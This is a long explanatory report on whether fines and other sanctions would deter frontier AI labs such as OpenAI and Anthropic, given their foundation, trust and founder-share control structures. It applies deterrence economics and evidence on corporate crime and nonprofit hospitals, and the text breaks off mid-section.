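# Which sanctions would deter AI labs with unusual ownership structures

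## Which AI labs have unusual owners, and who controls them?

Frontier labs are the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Lawmakers have begun to write rules for them, and those rules need consequences for labs that break them. A sanction is any cost or restriction that a public authority or court imposes because of what a lab did or failed to do, such as a fine, a criminal charge, a ban on selling a model, or a claim on a director's own savings. Deterrence is the effect that the threat of a sanction has on conduct before anyone imposes one.

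Theories of corporate deterrence mostly assume a company whose shareholders elect the directors, who in turn hire and fire the chief executive. A fine lowers the value of the shares, so the people who lose money also have the power, at least on paper, to make the company behave differently. Two of the leading labs are structured differently. At OpenAI, a nonprofit foundation with about a quarter of the shares appoints every director. At Anthropic, a trust whose members own no part of the company elects most of the board, while seven founders with roughly a tenth of the equity control the general shareholder vote.

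It is unclear whether this makes the two labs harder to deter. Any answer has to start with who holds which power. It also has to rely on theory, other industries, or how the labs have behaved under other kinds of pressure, because no court or regulator has yet imposed most of these sanctions on a frontier lab.

### The public benefit corporation

OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations (PBCs) under Delaware law. A PBC can issue shares, pay dividends and list on a stock exchange like any other for-profit company, but its directors must weigh more than stockholders' financial interests. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, the company has to balance those interests with the interests of people whom its conduct materially affects and a specific public purpose written into its charter.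 Anthropic's purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's long-term benefit.

In practice this duty protects directors more than it binds them. If investors sue a board for holding back a profitable model on safety grounds, the board can cite the company's public purpose in its defense. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch's reporting, describes this protection as the main effect of the corporate form. A board that releases the model anyway can usually argue that it weighed the competing interests and decided in favor of release. Delaware's statute lets stockholders sue over that balance only if their holding is large enough. The company must report to its stockholders on the public benefit at least every two years, but it doesn't have to report to the public.

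Anthropic explains on its page about the trust that the public benefit corporation (PBC) form makes it legal for directors to weigh public interests against stockholder value, but does not make them directly accountable to anyone besides stockholders or give them an incentive to consider the public. A company can also drop PBC status, as Elon Musk's lab xAI did in 2024 after starting as a PBC in 2023.

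A lab's status as a public benefit corporation (PBC) is a poor guide to who controls it, because shareholders still elect the board of an ordinary PBC. OpenAI and Anthropic differ from other companies mainly in having another body above or beside the shareholders.

### OpenAI

A group that included Sam Altman and Elon Musk founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015. A nonprofit has no owners, and its donors get nothing back. A board decides how to pursue its charitable purpose, which in OpenAI's case was to make sure that advanced AI benefits humanity.

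Training large models soon cost more than donors would give. In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money, and left the nonprofit's board in control of it. Under this "capped-profit" structure, investors accepted a limit on their returns, and anything above it belonged to the nonprofit. Microsoft became the largest outside backer. The board's control faced its one serious test in November 2023, when the directors dismissed Altman as chief executive and reinstated him within days.

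In October 2025 OpenAI removed its cap on investors' profits by turning its commercial arm into OpenAI Group PBC, whose investors hold ordinary shares. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, gave up its claim to profits above the cap in exchange for shares. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) puts the foundation's stake at 26%. Microsoft, other investors and employees own the rest.

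The Foundation owns only 26% of OpenAI Group but controls it, because it alone can appoint and remove the company's directors. According to Fortune (2026), this power is how the nonprofit kept control through the restructuring. The power also appears in a memorandum with California's attorney general, one of the agreements OpenAI made with California and Delaware so that their attorneys general would not oppose the restructuring.

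EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that on December 31, 2025, the Foundation held about $140.2 billion in OpenAI shares and $26.8 billion in rights to more. The shares were a 26% stake, which implies that the whole company was worth roughly $540 billion. The holding makes the Foundation the largest charity in the United States, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which draws on the New York Times. The Foundation gave away about $41 million during 2025. Nearly all the money it could give is therefore still unspent and depends on OpenAI's share price, which gives the Foundation a financial stake in the company's success that a purely supervisory body would lack.

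The Foundation's board has a Safety and Security Committee (SSC) with unusual power. Stokel-Walker reports that it can order changes to safety procedures and even halt the release of a model that has met the company's own safety thresholds. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not the commercial one. Paul Christiano, who joined the Foundation's board in September 2026, attends the commercial board's meetings as a non-voting observer.

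These two are exceptions, because many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the company they supervise. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit tax law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks the 2025 settlement protects the mission better than earlier proposals, under which the nonprofit would mostly have handed out grants. She still worries about the overlap: "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

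The committee can intervene in release decisions but does not ordinarily make them. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company handles catastrophic risks, an internal advisory group assesses each model and recommends safeguards. Altman, the chief executive, or someone he designates then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. A regulator who wants to change a release decision is therefore trying to influence Altman first, and the Foundation only if its directors are willing to overrule him.

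OpenAI may follow Anthropic onto the stock market. It submitted confidential listing papers to the Securities and Exchange Commission in June 2026 but said it had not settled the timing (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). Anthropic had disclosed its own plans a week earlier (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *OpenAI Files Confidential SEC Paperwork for IPO*). Going public would not in itself end the Foundation's right to choose directors, but it would force OpenAI to publish far more about how that right works. Aprill's other complaint is that companies like OpenAI disclose too little for outsiders to judge their governance.

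### Anthropic

Dario and Daniela Amodei and five other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic as a for-profit company in 2021, and no charity controls it. Its unusual feature is the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body of up to five trustees who generally elect most of the company's directors but have no financial interest in it.

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance by the lawyers who drafted the trust, describes its original design. The trustees would hold a special class of stock, Class T, and use it to elect one of Anthropic's five directors at first, then two, and eventually three, as time passed or the company reached fundraising milestones. The board has since grown to seven. The trust has had the right to elect four of the seven since February 2026, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026).

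When Anthropic filed its prospectus in October 2026, its trust had four trustees and one vacancy. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the trustees: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and chairs the trust; Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Anthropic's announcement of Bernanke's appointment states that trustees hold no equity and take no share of the profits. They choose their successors by majority vote, for one-year terms that they can renew indefinitely.

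A fine on Anthropic would cost the trustees nothing. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the prospectus explicitly gives them no authority over strategy or daily management. They can advise and choose directors. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule requiring the decision to release a dangerous model to go to the board.

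The prospectus divides Anthropic's stock into five classes. The "general vote" below covers matters that go to stockholders as a whole, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other ordinary shareholders | One vote per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
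| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |
| F | A company that the seven co-founders own (a single share) | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (a single share) | Election and removal of the Class T directors, a majority of the board | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |

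The founders need Class F because they do not own enough of Anthropic to control it otherwise. Lichtenberg reports that each of the seven founders has about 240 million Class A shares, and that Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a fund for charitable giving. Those figures imply that the founders together own about 10%.

Anthropic's founders could keep control with even less equity. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and could give away 98% and still have a say in how the Class F share votes. If most of the founders cannot agree on a vote, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as those of Class A holders. The share disappears once the founders' company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The founders could therefore lose most of their wealth and keep the same 50.1% of the vote, whereas an ordinary controlling shareholder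 who loses a fortune may have to sell shares and the votes attached to them.

#### When founders and employees can overrule the trust

The founders cannot use Class F shares to remove the trust's directors, because those shares carry no vote on the trust's four seats. But the board's nominating committee can refuse the trust's choice for one of those seats, called the "designated" seat, or its attempt to remove that seat's occupant without alleging misconduct. Anthropic's employees then vote on the question, 凤凰网 reported, citing TechCrunch.

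Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and one of its founders, sits on that committee. Nasdaq, where Anthropic lists its shares, normally expects independent directors to fill it. According to the Reuters report in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic seated her under an exemption from that rule, which it has because the trust's hold over the board makes it a "controlled company". She therefore helps decide whether to accept the trust's choice, and if the committee refuses, the people who vote on it work for her.

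That one seat gives the trust's directors their majority of four out of seven. To replace the chief executive against the founders' wishes, the trust would need all four of its directors to agree, including one whom the committee and the staff may have kept in place over the trust's objection.

After a close reading of the prospectus, the writer Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the founders will largely run Anthropic for as long as Class F lasts, and that they and the employees can together overrule the trust (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*). This looks like a change from the earlier arrangement, or at least a more visible version of it. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) found no clause in the pre-listing charter that let other shareholders override the trust, and guessed that any such mechanism was in the trust agreement, which was not public then.

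The trust was legally entitled to a majority on the board, but in October 2026 it did not have one because one of its four seats was vacant. That left three directors from the trust and three from elsewhere, and under the charter at the time, the chief executive broke ties.

#### What the listing changed

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026. Before that, according to loops, common shareholders elected two directors (the Amodei siblings), holders of preferred stock elected one (Yasmin Razavi of the venture firm Spark Capital), and the trust elected four. The trust still elects four, but the founders now decide the other three seats through their share, including the one the venture investors had a right to fill.

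Anthropic's founders gained the most control. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* noted beforehand that the company's leaders had never had extra voting power. The public gained very little say, because Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of shareholder votes, according to the prospectus quoted by Lichtenberg.

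The listing also raised money from owners who have no say in the company. Alongside the public offering of about $81 billion, seven technology companies, including Google, NVIDIA and Microsoft, bought $26 billion of Class N shares in a private sale. Zinner puts the resulting stakes at 14.6% for Amazon and 13.4% for Google, before a small dilution from extra shares. Together, Amazon and Google would bear 28% of any loss in Anthropic's value from a sanction, but they cannot vote on directors.

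Supply contracts could give Anthropic's suppliers leverage that their shares do not. Zinner describes contracts that set when Anthropic can draw on financing, which delivery milestones trigger payments and what happens if it fails to pay rent, but found no evidence that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

The arrangement will change again when the founders leave. Once Class F lapses, the board will split into three groups of directors with staggered three-year terms, a structure that companies once widely used to resist hostile takeovers. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on, and describes it as a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees' backgrounds support his description, since they are strong on health, economics, physics and national security, and none of the four made a career in AI.

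### Labs with more familiar owners

Google DeepMind is a subsidiary of Alphabet, Google's parent company. It has no separate shareholders or independent board, so Alphabet would bear any penalty on it. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, answers to Alphabet's management. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold a majority of Alphabet's votes.

Meta develops its models in-house under Mark Zuckerberg, its chairman and chief executive, who controls most of the votes through a special class of shares. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* places Anthropic's plan in the same tradition. But Zuckerberg's votes decide Meta's whole board, while Anthropic's Class F share decides three of seven seats.

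xAI has moved furthest from where it began. After it gave up its PBC status it remained under Musk's control, and in February 2026 it became part of SpaceX, his rocket company. A sanction on xAI now falls on a business that also launches satellites for the American government.

| Lab | Who appoints the board | Who owns the economic value | Who can remove the chief executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group PBC | The Foundation (26%); Microsoft, other investors and employees | OpenAI Group's board, which the Foundation can replace |
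| Anthropic | The trust elects four of seven, with a possible employee vote on one; the founders' share decides the other three | Public investors, founders, employees and partners, including Amazon (14.6%) and Google (13.4%) | The board; the trust's directors can do it alone only if all four agree |
| Google DeepMind | No independent board; Page and Brin hold most of the votes for Alphabet's | Alphabet's shareholders | Alphabet's management |
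| Meta | Zuckerberg, through his majority of the votes | Meta's shareholders | The board, which Zuckerberg's votes elect |
| xAI | No independent board; Musk controls SpaceX's | SpaceX's shareholders | SpaceX's board, which Musk controls |

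## When does the threat of punishment change what a company does?

Economists who study punishment usually start with a much simpler company than OpenAI or Anthropic. It has one decision-maker, who wants to make money and treats a possible penalty as one more cost. Trusts, foundations and founders' shares complicate this model.

### The expected sanction

Becker's essay *Crime and Punishment* (1974; first published in 1968) argues that people break the law when they expect to gain more from it than from any other use of their time and money. In his account, criminals have ordinary motives but face different potential gains and losses.

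The threat of punishment then comes down to two numbers: the probability *p* that the authorities catch and convict the offender, and the size *f* of the penalty. Multiplying them gives the expected sanction. A company that cares only about its average profit will pass up an offense that would gain it *g* if

*p* × *f* > *g*

which means that the penalty has to exceed *g* divided by *p*.

Suppose a lab could earn an extra $200 million (an invented figure) by skipping a legally required safety test and releasing its model a month early. The fine needed to deter it rises quickly as the chance of detection falls.

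| Chance of a penalty | Fine that exactly cancels a $200 million gain |
|---|---|
| 100% | $200 million |
| 50% | $400 million |
| 25% | $800 million |
| 10% | $2 billion |
| 1% | $20 billion |

Disgorgement, a court order to give up profits made through wrongdoing, is therefore not enough to deter this lab. It would cost the lab $200 million, but if the chance of that is one in four, the lab loses $50 million on average and still comes out $150 million ahead. To make the wrongdoing unprofitable on average, the court would have to take the profit and add a fine of more than $600 million.

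Many corporate offenses probably belong near the bottom of the table, for reasons Coffee gave in *No Soul to Damn* (1981). Customers who overpay because of price-fixing, or who use a toxic product, may never find out. Price-fixing requires several companies and many employees, any of whom might talk, whereas a safety violation can stay inside one firm. Safety violations also tend to involve judgment calls. The people making them may not think they are breaking the law, so they may see almost no risk of punishment, and prosecutors may struggle to prove intent. A skipped safety test at an AI lab looks more like these violations than like price-fixing.

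Becker showed that doubling the fine has the same effect as doubling the chance of detection, as the formula implies, only for offenders who are indifferent to risk. Those who dislike risk respond more to a larger penalty, and those who enjoy it respond more to a higher chance of conviction. Judges had long believed that the chance of conviction matters more than the size of the penalty, which Becker pointed out implies that offenders enjoy risk. The early statistical studies he cited mostly supported the judges' view, but they covered felonies such as robbery and car theft, so they are weak evidence about companies.

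Detection also costs money, because someone has to pay for investigators and courts, while a fine only moves money from the offender to the public. In Becker's model, if offenders are indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy is therefore to catch almost nobody and impose enormous fines on the few who are caught. Becker noted that this policy could fail because judges and juries may refuse to convict if the punishment looks excessive. It could also fail because the offender may not have the money to pay the fine.

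### Penalties a company cannot pay

Coffee called this second obstacle the "deterrence trap". He imagined a company worth $10 million that could gain $1 million from a crime. If the chance of a penalty is 8%, the fine has to be at least $12.5 million to deter the crime, which is more than the company has. Raising the fine to $50 million would not add any deterrence, since the smaller fine would already take everything. Courts also cannot threaten the company with prison, as they can a person who has no money.

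Better detection can avoid the deterrence trap. If the chance of a penalty rises from 8% to 20%, a fine of just over $5 million is enough to deter the company, and the company can pay it. This is a good reason to make penalties for companies more likely rather than more severe, and it does not depend on anyone's attitude to risk.

Even a fine that took all of a company's wealth would not deter it if the chance of a penalty were smaller than the gain divided by that wealth. This threshold is 10% for the company in Coffee's example. For OpenAI, at a value of roughly $540 billion, it would be about 0.04% for a gain of $200 million. A statute's maximum fine would limit the penalty long before OpenAI's wealth did. But for a lasting lead over rivals worth $50 billion, the threshold would rise to about 9%.

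Share value also overstates what a lab could pay. Coffee accepted that a company could borrow to pay a fine or spread it over several years, but doubted that banks would lend much to a newly convicted firm that expected lawsuits. A lab whose value rests on expected growth could lose much of that value just when it needed the money.

Coffee wrote mainly about crimes. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows how the same limit on deterrence applies to accidents. A company is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full penalty or damages, and the part it cannot pay does not deter it. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000.

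His model has a company choosing how much care to take. Let *x* be the cost of care, *p(x)* the chance of an accident, which falls as care increases, and *L* the harm if one happens. The best level of care for society as a whole minimizes

*x* + *p(x)* × *L*

A company that is indifferent to risk and has assets *y*, smaller than *L*, instead minimizes *x* + *p(x)* × *y*, so it spends too little on safety.

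Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with assets of $100 million and a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses. Suppose an accident would cost $5 billion, and $10 million of extra safety equipment would cut its probability from 2% to 1%. The equipment would prevent $50 million of expected harm, so it is well worth buying. But it would save the utility only 1% of $100 million, or $1 million, so the utility would not buy it. The utility might also build a plant that should not be built, because it ignores most of the damage the plant could do.

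The legal rule makes some difference. Under strict liability a company pays for any accident it causes, while under a negligence rule it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Shavell found that judgment-proof companies take more care under negligence, because a careful company escapes liability altogether. If the utility has $700 million in assets, under strict liability it expects to pay $14 million without the equipment. With the equipment, it would spend $10 million and still expect to pay $7 million, for a total of $17 million, so it does not buy the equipment. Under negligence, it does buy the equipment, because spending $10 million removes the whole $14 million.

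This depends on courts knowing how much care is enough, which Shavell's model assumes. That is a strong assumption for frontier AI, because the developers themselves disagree about which safeguards are adequate.

Economists often treated undetected offenders and insolvent ones as the same problem until Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan proposed separating the two in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*. The distinction matters for policy because a larger penalty can make up for a low chance of detection, but it won't further deter a company that already stands to lose everything it has.

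Insurance is the usual remedy for insolvency, but judgment-proof companies have little reason to buy it. If the person with $30,000 bought $100,000 of coverage, 70% of the premium would pay for losses that victims would otherwise bear. Governments can make insurance compulsory or require a minimum level of assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that both can keep out small firms whose activities are worthwhile, and that insurance can make companies less careful if the insurer cannot see how much care they take.

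Frontier labs can afford to pay for most accidents, but perhaps not for the ones that worry regulators most. If an AI model helped someone cause $5 trillion of damage, a company worth $540 billion could cover at most about 11% of it. In Shavell's economic model, the company would take too few precautions against such an event, even if it were certain to be held responsible.

### Why a company is not one person

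Shareholders pay a corporate fine, but an employee decides whether to skip a safety test. Coffee used the word "overspill" for how fines hurt people who did nothing wrong. A manager who expects a $2 million bonus for launching on time, and plans to change jobs before any investigation ends, might take a risk that could cost the company $500 million. The company can take back the bonus but can't recover the $500 million, because its employees couldn't pay that much either. The people who control a company may also bear only a small part of a fine. Anthropic's founders, for example, control the general vote but would bear only about a tenth.

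Coffee thought prosecutors should pursue both the company and the individuals responsible. A fine on the company deters misconduct indirectly, by giving the company a reason to supervise its staff.

*The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (Arlen, 1994) shows that strict liability can discourage a company from looking for crimes by its employees. Under strict liability, the company is penalized for those crimes however hard it tried to prevent them. An internal audit deters some employees from breaking the law, which reduces the company's expected penalties. But the audit also uncovers violations and creates records that prosecutors can obtain. If those records raise the expected penalties by more than the deterrence lowers them, the company is better off not auditing.

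An example with invented numbers shows how the incentive arises and how a lower penalty for companies that report could reverse it. The example leaves out the cost of the audit.

| What the company does | Violations a year | Chance of a penalty for each | Penalty for each | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not audit | 20 | 10% | $50 million | $100 million |
| Audits but does not report | 12 | 40% | $50 million | $240 million |
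| Audits and reports, for a reduced penalty | 12 | 100% | $5 million | $60 million |

The audit prevents eight violations a year, but under strict liability it also costs the company an extra $140 million in fines. Doubling the fine to $100 million doubles that cost to $280 million, which gives the company more reason not to audit.

Liability may give frontier labs an especially strong reason to test less, because much of the evidence that a model is dangerous comes from the developer's own tests. A lab that runs fewer tests has less evidence to hand over. This is an inference from Arlen's theory, and nobody has measured whether labs test less when they face more liability.

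The last row of the table simplifies the answer in Arlen and Kraakman (1997), *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*. They compared strict liability with rules that reduce the penalty for companies that run compliance programs or report wrongdoing. They favored combining the two, with a high default penalty and a much lower one for companies that monitor themselves, report what they find and cooperate. Without the high default penalty, a company has little to gain by reporting. If the reduced penalty fell to zero, the company would have less reason to prevent violations.

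The authorities also have to distinguish real monitoring from paperwork. Laufer (1999), in *Corporate Liability, Risk Shifting, and the Paradox of Compliance*, warned that credit for compliance can move the risk of liability from the company to its employees. A company may then spend just enough on compliance to protect itself and become less careful. At an AI lab, the equivalent would be a long safety report based on tests that were unlikely to find anything.

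Corporate liability may also work in a way the formula leaves out. Arlen and Kornhauser, in *Deterring Corporate Crime*, argue that punishing a company expresses social condemnation and that this condemnation affects how its employees judge misconduct. If so, a fine too small to cancel the gain could still change some behavior.

### What studies of corporate crime have found

The evidence is less clear than the theory. For *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, the most thorough review of that evidence, Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014) searched 41 databases and other sources for studies of laws, punishments and regulation. They included experiments, surveys and statistical analyses of official records, and calculated average effects separately for individuals, companies and geographic areas.

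They calculated 25 averages. Sixteen pointed toward deterrence, but only four were statistically significant. The table gives the main company-level results from studies that compared companies at a single point in time. Positive numbers mean less crime. Correlations and standardized differences are on different scales, so their sizes can't be compared.

| Type of measure | Estimates | Scale | Average effect | 95% interval |
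|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laws | 5 | Difference | 0.021 | 0.00 to 0.04 |
| Punitive sanctions | 10 | Correlation | 0.083 | −0.02 to 0.18 |
| Punitive sanctions | 5 | Difference | 0.204 | −1.10 to 1.50 |
| Regulatory policy | 18 | Correlation | −0.061 | −0.18 to 0.06 |
| Regulatory policy | 8 | Difference | 0.871 | 0.44 to 1.30 |
| Several measures together | 6 | Correlation | 0.114 | 0.01 to 0.22 |

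Punishment alone had no reliable effect. Regulatory policy, which includes inspections and agency resources, had a large effect in one group of studies and none in another. Only combinations of measures worked consistently, for both individuals and companies, and their effects were small.

Even these modest results may overstate how well punishment deters companies. Studies without statistical controls found more deterrence than studies with them, and non-experimental studies found more than experiments. Simpson and colleagues suggest that some of the apparent effect might come from the damage a prosecution does to a company's reputation rather than from the prosecution itself.

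However, the studies mostly tested weak threats. Simpson and colleagues note that corporate offenders generally run a low risk of detection and that fines are often smaller than the harm. In Becker's formula, a small fine multiplied by a small probability should deter very little, so the theory roughly predicts a null result. Legislators cannot infer from that result how a company would respond to a near-certain penalty larger than its gain.

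The US Justice Department's CrimeSolutions review, *Corporate crime deterrence*, therefore goes too far in rating deterrence strategies "Ineffective" against corporate crime. The rating is based on three of the averages in the table, all too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit. It leaves out the eight estimates that favored regulation and the studies of several measures together.

Two years later, most of the same team published a narrower analysis, *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), which used 80 estimates from 58 studies and reached much the same result. Regulatory policy was the only single measure that significantly deterred companies, though not in every type of study, while combinations of measures did so consistently. The team recommends regular inspections with some education and cooperation, backed by a mixture of other measures. The International Initiative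 for Impact Evaluation, which grades research reviews, has high confidence in the earlier review by Simpson and colleagues but low confidence in this one, so it adds less support than it seems to. *In Search of Donald Campbell*, by the criminologist Braithwaite (2016), welcomed the newer analysis but cautioned that the studies behind most of its tests had limits.

This evidence doesn't settle whether certainty of punishment matters more than severity for companies, because neither review compared the two directly. The results for inspections are encouraging, but an inspector also explains the rules and gets problems fixed, which can improve compliance without deterring anyone.

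Studies that follow companies over time are better suited to showing cause and effect. *Understanding Corporate Criminal Careers* (Kluin, Schell-Busey and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 such studies from Europe, Australia and the United States and found "limited evidence favoring deterrence". New laws or criminal sanctions reduced reoffending in some studies, but in others sanctions had little effect on whether companies broke environmental rules again.

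Offending was also very uneven across companies. One study in their review followed 567 Dutch companies that handle dangerous substances from 2007 to 2021, and found that 11% of them committed a third of the violations. Another followed 3,385 large American companies and classified almost 85% of them as never or almost never offending. An average effect across all companies can therefore hide a strong effect on a few, and is a poor guide to what any particular AI lab would do.

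### Rare disasters and competitive races

These studies mostly count fairly common offenses. In the review by Simpson and colleagues, about 48% of the estimates concerned environmental violations and 30% financial ones. Consumer safety violations are probably the closest match to releasing a dangerous AI model, but they made up only 0.6% of the estimates, which works out to a single estimate.

More data of the same kind would not help much in measuring whether sanctions prevent catastrophes. The Dutch study covered about 8,500 company-years, a large sample for this field. If each company had a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the expected number over the whole study would be less than one, so researchers could not detect the effect of a sanction that halved the risk. The handful of frontier labs will not provide enough cases either.

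A legislator can partly avoid this problem by penalizing violations that come before a disaster, such as skipping a required test or concealing an incident. Inspectors can find these violations, and a lab can afford to pay the full penalty. The existing studies are more relevant to such rules, but they cannot show how much compliance would reduce the chance of a catastrophe.

Competition also changes what a lab gains by breaking the rules. Suppose the lab that could earn $200 million by skipping a test has a 25% chance of being penalized. If it expects its rivals to run their tests, any fine above $800 million will deter it. But if it expects them to skip theirs, and would lose another $800 million in business by falling behind, skipping the test is worth $1 billion and the fine has to exceed $4 billion.

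A penalty that every lab expects its rivals to face can be much smaller than one aimed at a single lab. If some competitors are in countries where the regulator has no power, the penalty has to be larger again. The reviews give little help in estimating how much larger, because they group studies by the type of measure and by who broke the law, and don't isolate what companies expected their competitors to do. Kluin and colleagues report that some studies link corporate offending to poor financial prospects, pressure to meet shareholders' expectations and industry norms, all of which could matter in a race between labs.

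A lab that expects to become worthless if it falls behind would be especially hard to deter. If it lost the race, it would have little left to lose from a fine, and if it won, the fine might look affordable.

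## Does a lab with a mission respond to penalties differently?

So far the lab in these examples has cared only about money. OpenAI and Anthropic also have missions. Whether putting a mission first makes people worry less about fines depends on what would tempt them to break a rule.

### Profit and mission in one formula

Suppose a lab's leaders care about the lab's money and about progress on its mission. They give money a weight of *a* for its own sake and the mission a weight of *b*, and each dollar buys *k* units of progress. A dollar is then worth

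*w* = *a* + *b* × *k*

to them. As before, breaking a rule earns the lab *g* and brings an expected sanction of *p* × *f*. It might also help or harm the mission directly, whatever it does to the lab's finances, and *v* stands for the value the leaders put on that effect. They will break the rule if

*w* × (*g* − *p* × *f*) + *v* > 0

so the expected sanction deters them only if

*p* × *f* > *g* + *v* / *w*

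If *v* is zero, *w* makes no difference, because leaders who care little about money care as little about the profit from breaking the rule as they do about the fine. Indifference to money makes a fine less effective only when the leaders have some other reason to break the rule.

The table applies this to the lab that could earn $200 million by skipping a safety test and would face a 25% chance of a penalty for doing so. The values of *w* and *v* are invented. A *v* of $50 million means the effect on the mission matters to these leaders as much as $50 million would to someone who cares only about money.

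| What the leaders believe | *w* | *v* | Fine needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only money matters | 1 | 0 | $800 million |
| Money matters little, and the test is irrelevant to the mission | 0.1 | 0 | $800 million |
| Money matters little, and skipping the test helps the mission a bit | 0.1 | $50 million | $2.8 billion |
| Money buys progress on the mission, and skipping the test helps a bit | 1 | $50 million | $1 billion |
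| Falling behind rivals would harm the world | 1 | $5 billion | $20.8 billion |
| Money matters little, and skipping the test harms the mission a bit | 0.1 | −$50 million | None |

Both labs probably value money largely for what it buys, which is why OpenAI took on investors. A leader with no wish to get rich would still mind losing $1 billion that the lab could have spent on computing power, so fines should deter such a leader about as well as an ordinary executive.

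A lab is much harder to deter if its leaders believe that falling behind would harm the world. In *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024) describe reasoning that could lead to this belief: one lab's caution does the world no good if its competitors "plow ahead at breakneck speed". They raise this as a weakness of nonprofit control, but a lab's leaders could use the same reasoning to excuse skipping a test.

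OpenAI's charter commits the company to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project with compatible values if that project comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. Not For Private Gain (2026), a review by two advocacy groups of how well OpenAI has kept its restructuring agreements, found that the company has given little public sign of how it now regards that promise.

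Fines could still deter leaders who think that falling behind is dangerous, if they also think money helps them stay ahead. If they value a dollar for the lab ten times as much as an ordinary owner does, *w* is 10 and the fine needed drops from $20.8 billion to $2.8 billion. A penalty that delayed the lab's work would worry them more directly.

### Evidence from hospitals

Nobody has compared how AI labs with different types of ownership respond to fines. American hospitals are a useful proxy because nonprofit, for-profit and public hospitals do similar work under the same payment rules.

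There is a theoretical reason to expect nonprofits to respond less to penalties. In *Not-for-Profit Entrepreneurs*, Glaeser and Shleifer (2001) explain why even a selfish founder might choose nonprofit status. The people who control a nonprofit cannot take its profits as cash. They can spend them on better offices, lighter workloads or a better product, but each dollar spent that way is worth only *d* dollars in cash to them, where *d* is less than 1.

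A for-profit owner in this model keeps cutting costs until another dollar's worth of effort saves $1. A nonprofit manager stops sooner, when that effort saves 1/*d* dollars, or $2 if *d* is one half. Some cuts lower quality in ways that customers could never prove in court, so customers will pay more to a nonprofit, which has less reason to make those cuts.

Glaeser and Shleifer did not study penalties, but the same discount should apply to them. If *d* is one half, a $100 million fine bothers the nonprofit's manager only as much as a $50 million fine bothers an owner, while complying takes both the same effort. The theory fits the AI labs poorly in one respect, because their employees own shares and can turn profits into cash.

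Duggan (2000) tested the idea in *Hospital Ownership and Public Medical Spending*. In 1990 California began making extra payments to hospitals where at least 25% of costs came from uninsured patients or patients on Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes. A typical hospital just below that line could gain about $3 million the following year by attracting a few more of these patients. The payments depended on days of Medicaid care, so they made Medicaid patients much more profitable, but not uninsured patients.

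Duggan followed 397 hospitals from 1987 to 1995 and found that nonprofit hospitals pursued money as eagerly as for-profit ones. Both drew Medicaid patients away from public hospitals, whose share of Medicaid patients fell from more than 42% to 29% in five years. The public hospitals' share of uninsured patients rose from 38% to 48%.

Nonprofits and for-profits also used the proceeds in much the same way. For every $100 of extra payments, net worth rose by $85 at nonprofits and $100 at for-profits, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most of the money went into financial assets, and Duggan found no significant increase in spending on buildings or equipment.

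Public hospitals barely responded, because local governments cut their subsidies by about as much as the program paid them. Economists call this a soft budget constraint. By the same logic, a fine would do little to deter a lab, whatever its mission, if its parent company or government covered the loss.

Duggan measured the response to a reward, and people may respond differently to a threat. David Becker, Kessler and McClellan came closer to testing penalties in *Detecting Medicare Abuse* (2004). They took a random 20% sample of patients on Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans, who were hospitalized between 1994 and 1998 with any of six illnesses prone to abusive billing. They compared bills across states and years with different levels of spending on fighting fraud.

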